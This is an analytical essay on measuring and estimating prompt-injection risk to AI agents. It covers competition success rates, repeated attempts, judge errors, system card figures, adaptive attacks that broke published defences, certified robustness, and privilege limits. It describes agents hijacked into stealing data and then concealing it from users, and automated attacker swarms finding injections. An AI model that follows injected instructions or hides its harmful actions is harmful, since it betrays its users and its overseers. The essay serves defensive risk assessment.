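In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then concealed it in its final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final reply passed the judge in roughly half of those, so dropping the concealment requirement would have nearly doubled its measured success rate. A company estimating its losses should count every stolen contract, whether or not the agent concealed the theft. It might assign a higher loss to concealed thefts, because nobody is likely to step in and limit the damage.

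Unlike most real attackers, participants could also read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems right for an average attacker but less so for a skilled one, because the rates average over all participants, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A company that expects a skilled attacker should not treat the average as an upper bound.

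In a second experiment, the researchers selected 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model and tried them on all the models. Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of them, five times its rate in the competition. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B failed against 53%. The order of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the competition by a wide margin, but it failed against 45% of the selected attacks, a lower rate than Qwen3 VL and one of Amazon's models. A buyer worried about criminals who share lists of proven attacks should give this experiment more weight than the competition.

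Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and another contest against agents in their production software. Repeating the competition with new scenarios and models should keep the results current, but a change in the rate between rounds may reflect harder scenarios or better participants as well as changes in the models.

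### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Fifty independent emails that each work 1% of the time gave a 40% chance of at least one success. For 100, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But testers would also find a 1% success rate if the attack always worked in 1% of situations and never worked in the rest. An attacker who made 100 attempts in one situation would then still have only a 1% chance of success, because every attempt would have the same result as the first.

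Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds in a given situation, where p varies between situations. If the attempts within each situation are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ over the situations. Any variation in p makes this chance lower than the result of putting the average p into the formula.

The two cases can also lead to different expected losses, though both give one expected success per 100 attempts. In the first case, the successes are spread over many situations, while in the second, one situation in a hundred produces 100 successes and the others produce none. If every success costs the company money, as with repeated fraudulent payments, the expected loss is the same. If the attacker wants a single contract that can only be stolen once, the expected number of stolen contracts is 0.63 in the first case and 0.01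 in the second. Multiplying attempts by the success rate would overstate the loss in both cases, and by a factor of 100 in the second.

In the second case, an attacker can still succeed by moving between situations. If 1% of companies are always vulnerable, someone who sends one email to each of 100 companies has a 63% chance of finding at least one victim. The second case is therefore somewhat reassuring for the company assistant's owner, but it does little to hinder an attacker who can switch targets.

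Developers have published success rates for several numbers of attempts. To check which case is closer to the truth, the table compares those rates with what the independence formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the others from Schneier on Security.

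| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

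The results fall between the two extremes. If the same situations always failed, the rates would not have risen after the first attempt. If every situation were equally vulnerable, Opus 4.6 would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt instead of the 200th. The formula works tolerably for 10 or 15 attempts and badly for 100 or more. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply that each of the first ten attempts succeeded in about 4% of the remaining situations, but each of the next ninety succeeded in only about 0.65%, because the easier situations had already failed.

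The 2026 competition also suggests that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack, but only 13 did. This calculation is only a rough check because it assumes that participants spread their attempts evenly, which they didn't. Dziemian and colleagues also found that total successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. That doesn't mean the scenarios were equally vulnerable, because participants could return to a weak scenario with a new attack and add to the total each time.

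The chance of success varies between attacks as well as between situations. When the researchers repeated attacks that had already worked against a Claude or GPT model on that same model, at least half worked again. On average, attempts on Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0.5% of the time. An attacker who finds a good injection can therefore reuse it instead of going back to random attempts. Neither the independence formula nor the table above accounts for this.

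Making a model's replies more random can raise the chance that repeated attempts succeed without changing the success rate for a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models, varying how randomly the models picked their words. The rate of harmful replies stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. But the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 rose as the settings became more random, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. A developer who reported only the single-reply rate would have missed this increase.

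An assessor should therefore use a rate measured at roughly the number of attempts that the threat model allows. Extrapolating from 15 attempts to 20 is probably safe, but extrapolating from one to 1,000 isn't. Opus 4.5 withstood 100 attempts in 37% of situations, and no formula can predict whether it would withstand another 900 in those same situations.

### When a test finds no successes

An attack can have a nonzero success rate even if every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After 300 failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. For n attempts without a success, this bound is about 3/n.

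Suppose the company assistant will read hostile material 20,000 times a year. Even if all 300 test attacks fail, up to about 200 attacks a year could still succeed. To lower that upper bound to one a year, testers would need about 60,000 attempts without a success.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's model of July 2026. If the conditions were the same, this is a large improvement on the 31% for Opus 4.8. If the scenarios are a random sample of what a customer's agent will meet, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%, or about 460 successes in 20,000 exposures. The true rate may well be far lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that.

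When vulnerability varies a lot between scenarios, the number of different scenarios limits what a test can establish, even if each scenario is attempted many times. Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios make 1,290 attempts, for which the approximation gives a bound of about 0.23%. That bound is valid only if all the scenarios are equally vulnerable, and the published curves suggest that they aren't.

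Small numbers of successes leave wide ranges too. With five successes in 1,000 emails, the 95% confidence interval for the assistant's rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%, or three to 23 successes over 2,000 emails a year. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample. If the testers' emails were cruder than those of real attackers, the true rate could lie far outside it, and testing another 100,000 crude emails would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

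### Figures in system cards

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. The most comparable figures in recent cards come from a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks that people devised in its competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 1,810 such attacks, drawn from rounds held in early 2026, on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is the source of the 2.0% that Schneier on Security quotes for the same number of attempts.

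| Model | Who attacked it | Whose card | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | OpenAI | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | OpenAI | 1 | 0.21% |

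Astra's rate is about four times Opus 5's, but the two cards also give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The two tests may have used different selections of attacks, and OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Relative to Sol in the same card, Opus 5 has a tenth of the rate and Astra just under a third, which makes Astra about three times as vulnerable as Opus 5. This adjustment is crude, because it assumes that whatever raised Sol's rate would have raised the other models' rates in proportion. The figures are fairly convincing evidence that Astra is more vulnerable than Opus 5, but not of how much more.

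Astra's improvement over Sol looks larger in OpenAI's internal test, where the attack success rate per attempt fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate over 15 attempts fell only to about a third. The difference in attempts allowed doesn't explain the discrepancy. If attempts were independent, Astra's 0.21% per attempt would give about 3% over 15 attempts, well under the 8.5% that Gray Swan found, while Sol's 3.77% would give about 44%, well over either published figure.

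One plausible reason is that OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and its internal test uses GPT-Red's attacks. A model may resist the attacker it trained against better than it resists people who use other attacks. OpenAI tested jailbreaks with an attacker it had kept out of training, which is good practice, but the card doesn't describe a similar precaution for the prompt injection figure. A company choosing between models should give more weight to the outside test.

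Even the outside test uses a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. It is a good test of whether a model resists known attacks, but it can't measure how well the model would resist someone who knows its defences and designs new attacks around them. Gray Swan also didn't test the customer's own combination of model, tools and controls. The company assistant might do better than the card suggests, because an employee approves its outgoing mail, or worse, because it can search confidential files.

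### Why rates from different studies are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is that the underlying probabilities should be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one wouldn't show which drug is better, and research on jailbreaks often makes a similar comparison.

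A research team reported that its jailbreak method succeeded for 89% of harmful requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. However, the team took 392 responses per request for its own method and selected the most harmful one, but took only one response per request for the established method. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison therefore couldn't show which method was better, because giving the established method as many attempts might have closed much of the gap.

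Repetition may also explain much of the apparent effectiveness of other jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and gave each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak, using settings that made its responses highly random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a jailbreak that does no better than repeating the plain request offers little evidence that it is effective.

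The second condition is that each test accurately measures the probability it is meant to measure. One source of error is the choice of requests. The 160 requests included a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which the original researchers had classed as harmful. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers harmless questions will get a high "attack success rate" on such a test, even though answering them is not a failure.

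The other main source of error is the judge. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of responses, so testers usually have a program or another language model decide which attempts succeeded. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

t × α + f × (1 − α).

Suppose two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly. For model A, the judge correctly labels 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For model B, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. B appears much less safe, but the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is the same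 for both models.

Judges' errors can vary by model and by attack. Researchers have found that judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Some attacks can also produce garbled or invented output that a judge counts as a success, which inflates the attack's measured success rate.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the strongest models. If the true rate is 0.2%, and a judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 1% of failures, the measured rate is about 1.2%, six times the truth. Allowing 15 attempts makes this worse, because a judge with that error rate would report at least one success in about 14% of situations even if every attack failed. More testing doesn't help. If the testers know t and f, they can correct the average by solving the equation for α:

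α = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f).

To find t and f, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions, separately for each model and kind of attack. When α is well below f, a small mistake in estimating f can make the estimate of α badly wrong, so it is better to find a judge that makes fewer errors. The 2026 competition used a program to check whether the agent took the specified harmful action, which leaves less room for error than asking a model whether a reply seems harmful. A language model still scored the agent's final reply for concealment, and the organisers chose the passing score from experience with earlier contests without tuning it on the new data.

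For the company comparing two assistants, a valid test would use the same attacks, or the same attackers with equal time, and the same tasks, number of attempts and definition of success. The tasks should resemble the company's own, and someone should check the judge for errors on each assistant. The testers should also record the situation, the attack, the result and the judge's decision for every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a published rate because nobody kept such detailed records. With these records, an analyst can recalculate the rate for one attempt or fifteen, or for a stricter definition of success, without rerunning the test.

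## Attackers who adapt, and what tests and proofs can rule out

Testers have to choose their attacks before real attackers choose theirs. If the company assistant blocks 999 of 1,000 test emails, an attacker who learns how it blocks them can write a different kind of email. Many security researchers therefore treat a measured attack success rate as a minimum, and they can't tell from the test how much higher the true rate is.

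### Why a test gives a minimum

If a test covers only a sample of attacks, mostly known ones, and a real attacker studies the defence before choosing an attack, then a determined attacker will do at least as well as the tested attacks did, and possibly much better.

More precisely, let α(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against a given system. Let S be the set of attacks the testers tried and A the set of attacks available to the attacker. If A includes everything in S, then

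max α(a) over A ≥ max α(a) over S,

because the attacker could always fall back on the testers' best attack. The average over S, which is what most tests report, is lower still or at best equal.

The first premise still holds, but less strongly than it did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticised researchers for testing their defences mostly on fixed lists of old attacks or with weak automated searches. Some developers now also use automated attackers that learn from failed attempts, but these tests still cover only the attacks that one attacker found within one budget.

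The second premise requires the attacker to learn something about the defence. An outsider usually can't read the rules of the company's mail filter, but may be able to buy the same product and practise attacks on it. The failed attempts would then never appear in the company's logs. The attacker may not even need the same product. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 in their competition succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a strong model and use it on a weaker one without practising on that model first.

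The conclusion fails if the testers had advantages that the attacker lacks, as the participants in that competition did, because S then contains attacks that A doesn't. It also covers only the best available attack, while expected loss depends on all the attacks that arrive, including weak ones. A measured rate is therefore a lower bound for a capable attacker with at least the testers' access, but it could be too low or too high for the average attacker.

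### What happened when testers adapted

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives one of the clearest measurements of how much adaptation matters. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets hostile instructions while doing an ordinary task. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

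The testers developed the new attacks on one random subset of user tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% doesn't come from retrying each task until something worked. The attacks also worked in three simulated environments they weren't designed for. An attacker who knows the model but not the company might therefore do nearly as well as one who knows both.

CAISI separately tested repeated attempts at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. As in the tests of newer models, some tasks succeeded much more often than others. CAISI also warns against relying on the average, because the tasks do very different amounts of harm. For example, running a malicious program had both a high success rate and serious consequences.

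Nasr and colleagues applied the same idea to twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
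| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80%, 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of its own. The benchmarks differ too, so the table can't show which defence is best. It does show that the original figures were a poor guide to how the defences would perform against adaptive attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. For the first two defences in the table, the success rate of fixed attacks was as low as 1%.

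Some of this increase probably comes from the number of attempts, because a search can try many wordings on each case while a fixed list supplies only a few. The attackers also worked under favourable conditions. When attacking the detectors, for example, they could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing the company assistant could not. The MELON results give a rough idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker, since the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with full details.

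Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. This is a reasonable way to judge a claim of robustness, but a risk estimate also has to account for effort, since a defence that costs $10,000 to break would stop many attackers who could break one that costs $10 to break.

A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in every one, so the automated results alone would have been misleading. The comparison favors the humans because it combines the ideas of hundreds of people, but a company can't assume that its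 attackers will use only the weaker method.

### Defences since the re-test

In results from 2026, newer models resist old attacks very well, but stronger attackers can still break them. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

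They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated tools, and had a team of cooperating AI agents search for injections that would make that agent call an unrelated tool. The search reliably found such injections, even against models that had done well in the public tests. More capable attacking agents made every model they tested markedly less resistant, including four versions of Gemini and several open-weight models. An attack success rate can therefore go out of date even if the defended system never changes, because attackers get better models.

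Two features of the experiment limit what a company can infer from it. The researchers turned off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so they measured the models and not the finished products. Most of the unrelated tool calls were also harmless. In one scenario, the attack had to trick an agent booking a tutoring session into logging someone's vital signs. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure a model's ability to ignore stray instructions separately from its knowledge of what is dangerous. A model might follow a harmless injected instruction and still refuse to send a contract to a stranger. But the researchers also point out that an attacker may be able to combine harmless steps into a harmful action. For example, ransomware can be built from the routine steps of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

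Defences added to smaller models have not held up well either. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several on a small Qwen model. Averaged over the defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a small Llama model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, well below the 71% to 96% that Nasr and colleagues had found for the same three. The two studies used different models and cases, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the later one would think these defences considerably stronger, because an adaptive test also gives only a minimum for how often attacks can succeed.

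Some researchers have responded by making narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a way of training agents to resist injections, claims robustness only against attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. The researchers also tried an automated adaptive attacker, but in most configurations it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They didn't report this as a success for their defence, reasoning that a failed search is no evidence of robustness. That is the right policy, and it follows the advice in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, as quoted by SC Media, that researchers who propose a mitigation should try to break it themselves.

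### Attackers who reuse old methods

A company could object that all this concerns highly skilled attackers, while most of its own will be unskilled people copying attacks from the internet. Good evidence supports part of this objection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 injections that a deployed browser agent had met on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. When they replayed such injections word for word against current agents, the injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. Nasr and colleagues criticize detectors but agree that they are worth having because they can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

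The collection may slightly understate how skilled real attackers are. It contains only injections from pages that a classifier or a list of telltale phrases flagged, so it would miss any injection subtle enough to escape both. Even so, a company whose attackers only copy old injections could reasonably use the lower rate.

The trouble is that a few skilled attackers can change the total. Chen and colleagues also let an automated attacker revise the collected injections after each failure, and the average success rate rose to 78.79%, with a maximum of 95.41% for the most vulnerable agent. Suppose that an ordinary hostile email to the company assistant works 2% of the time and an adapted one 79% of the time. If attackers have adapted a share s of the emails, the overall rate is

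(1 − s) × 2% + s × 79%.

When one email in forty is adapted (s = 2.5%), the adapted emails already account for half of all successes. The company would need to know s quite accurately to estimate its losses, but a test can't measure s.

Unskilled attackers can also copy new methods. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a single participant contributed every example of a template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minimal changes. Others could reuse that template without the skill it took to find it. A company that estimates its risk from last year's common attacks is assuming that nobody will publish a better one this year.

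### Guarantees for small changes

For some systems, a mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the image can't much change how often each label comes up, because the noisy copies of the altered image overlap heavily with those of the original.

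Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every change whose size is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 0.58. The defender has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small, chosen chance of error. Within R, however, it applies to every attacker, including one who knows the whole defence and has unlimited computing power.

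Smoothing reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, an ordinary classifier of the type Cohen and colleagues used labels about three quarters of images correctly. Their smoothed version labelled 67% correctly, and for 49% the label was both correct and guaranteed against changes of size up to 0.5. Extending the guarantee to size 3 required so much noise that accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of images had a label that was both correct and guaranteed. Smoothing is also slow, since Cohen and colleagues ran the classifier 100,000 times to certify one image.

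Even a change of size 3 is small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0013, or about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 has a size of about 43, so such a certificate does not cover an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign. In a risk estimate, an analyst can use the certificate to enter a success probability of practically zero for changes smaller than R, but a sensible attacker will make a larger change.

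Text is harder still. Researchers have certified text classifiers against limited edits, such as replacing words with synonyms from a list. But someone who emails the company assistant can write anything, and enough edits can turn any email into any other. A guarantee that no edit can change a mail filter's label would therefore require the filter to give every email the same label, so it would block either all the company's mail or none of it.

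### The NIST proof

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, wrote the proof. It extends the reasoning in the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

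Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from a policy that divides prompts into acceptable ones and ones that the system should block. He assumes at first that prompts can be of any length. There are then infinitely many prompts to block, because anyone can lengthen a hostile prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. He represents the guardrails as a checker C, a program that examines a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 only if p really proves T. His main theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement T with

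C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The proof uses a version of Gödel's argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a large number n, and for a blocked prompt x let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, T must be true for some of them.
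3. Suppose the checker could confirm a proof of T for some x. Someone could then write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs in order until the checker confirms one, and outputs that x.
4. This program would be short. It has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, but the rest of it is fixed. For large enough n, the program is shorter than n.
5. A program shorter than n would then output x, which contradicts T. So the checker can never confirm such a proof.

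Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. He concludes from these theorems that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That last step doesn't seem to follow. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a mail filter can block an email without proving anything about that length. The theorem would also apply to a filter that blocks everything, since that filter can't prove T either, yet no hostile prompt gets past it. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the argument never produces one that gets through.

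A filter that blocks everything is useless, so the question is whether a useful filter can stop every hostile prompt. Vassilev makes a more convincing argument about this elsewhere in the paper, based on the ambiguity of language. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and any finite set of rules will probably misjudge some requests like it. This claim is plausible, and the record of broken defences supports it, but it doesn't depend on Gödel.

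Even if the conclusion is true, it has little effect on a risk estimate. It establishes that at least one successful prompt exists, but not how many there are, how long an attacker would need to find one, or how likely anyone is to try. It holds both for a system that fails against one in three jailbreaks and for a system that fails only against a single prompt nobody will ever write. It rules out only a success probability of exactly zero for all possible prompts, which no finite test could have justified anyway.

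Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find an attack. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal, he told NIST, is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". If that is the goal, the useful measurement is the resources an attacker needs to find a successful attack. The re-test of the twelve defences did not measure this.

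### Limiting what a deceived system can do

Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection with SQL injection in NIST's taxonomy. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he agrees that the two look alike but points out that SQL injection has a real remedy, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command.

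A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to prioritize its owner's instructions, or mark the parts of the prompt that are only data, and David C thinks both can make attacks harder. He advises customers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. He thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed, and that an owner who can't tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

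He therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that a stranger can talk into misusing its own powers. The designer should assume this will happen and use ordinary software to limit what the assistant can then do. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the company has no right to search its files, so the company assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading the stranger's email.

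A limit of this kind is much easier to put into a risk estimate than a filter. Suppose the company buys a filter that lowers the success rate of hostile emails from 0.5% to 0.05% in a test. The company's estimated loss falls by 90%, but only if attackers keep sending emails like those in the test. If they adapt, the rate could return to 0.5% or go higher.

Suppose the company instead restricts the assistant to a folder of files whose combined theft would cost $50,000. The loss from stolen files can't exceed $50,000, even if every hostile email succeeds. The analyst can therefore set the probability of success to 1 and still get a useful figure. This requires knowing which files the assistant can reach and what they are worth, and the company can find out both without predicting anyone's behaviour. The company also has to check that the restriction works, but file access restrictions are conventional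 software with a clear specification, which testers have long experience checking.

The bound covers only the harm that the limit addresses. The assistant could still put the wrong bank details in a summary, because writing summaries is its job. The ransomware example shows that limits on single actions may not prevent a harmful sequence of actions. Human approval is weaker than it appears, because the person approving a message may rely on what the assistant tells them about it. Attackers can also make an agent conceal what it has done.

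Some limits themselves depend on a language model. Progent, a defence that checks an agent's actions against a policy, can have a model update the policy as the agent works. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers attacked this part of their system and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. These rates are low, but they were measured on particular attacks, and others might succeed more often. A policy that a person wrote in advance, and that no email can change, avoids this problem.

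Fixed limits make an assistant less useful. If the company assistant can't search files while reading a stranger's email, it can't answer a new customer who asks for a price list, unless someone has put the list in a folder that strangers may see. Filters also make the assistant less useful when they block legitimate material. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model they asked to detect injections, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector they trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.4%, depending on the page's format. The company can measure both effects on its own mail before it decides, because its legitimate correspondents, unlike its attackers, won't change what they write to defeat the test.

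## How often attacks are tried and what they cost

Testers decide how many hostile emails to send the company assistant, so tests can't predict how many will arrive next year. They also can't show what a stolen contract will cost. The company must estimate both figures from records of real attacks, which are much sparser than the test results.

Published figures rarely measure either the attempt frequency or the loss magnitude. Most are counts of events that somebody noticed and chose to report.

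### Counts and rates

Suppose a security firm finds 300 prompt injections in its customers' email this year, up from 150 last year. If the number of email assistants among its customers also doubled, each assistant faces the same threat as before. What the company needs is a rate r, the number of attempts per unit of exposure, which it can multiply by its own exposure E:

attempts per year = r × E.

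The unit should be whatever the number of attempts grows with. For the company assistant, that is probably the amount of email from outside the company. For an agent that browses the web, it is the number of pages read, and for a public chatbot, it might be hours of use.

Exposure is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, in which 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Attacks on these governments' AI tools could therefore have risen by about half even if the risk to a government that already had them did not increase. These percentages measure exposure only roughly, because a state where five people use a chatbot counts the same as one where 5,000 do.

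Estimates of loss magnitude also need to count all successful attacks, including those that never became public. Suppose 100 attacks succeed in an industry in a year. Ninety-five cost $1,000 each and five cost $1 million each, so the average loss is about $51,000. If the press reports four of the large losses and two of the small ones, the average reported loss is $667,000, about 13 times the true average.

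The six reported attacks still account for $4 million of the $5.1 million lost, because the press missed only one large loss. The worst error comes from mixing sources. An analyst who multiplied the average loss in press reports by the number of successful attacks in complete logs would estimate the industry's losses at $67 million.

### Incident databases and vulnerability lists

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. The OECD runs a similar monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. Both include self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches and frauds that use cloned voices, so an analyst has to go through the entries to find attacks on AI systems. Both also depend heavily on press coverage, and a company that discovers a contract has been stolen has little reason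 to publicize it.

Neither collection records how many systems were in use without incident, so although both are good sources for what can happen, Kaplan and Garrick's first question, they are poor sources for the second, how likely it is. Attacks are also hard to count from the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS because these include exercises by researchers alongside real intrusions.

Lists of software flaws provide a different kind of evidence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In May 2025 it added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. Anyone who could reach a Langflow server could run code on it without logging in. The flaw is serious, but it is an ordinary missing password check, and exploiting it doesn't require deceiving a model.

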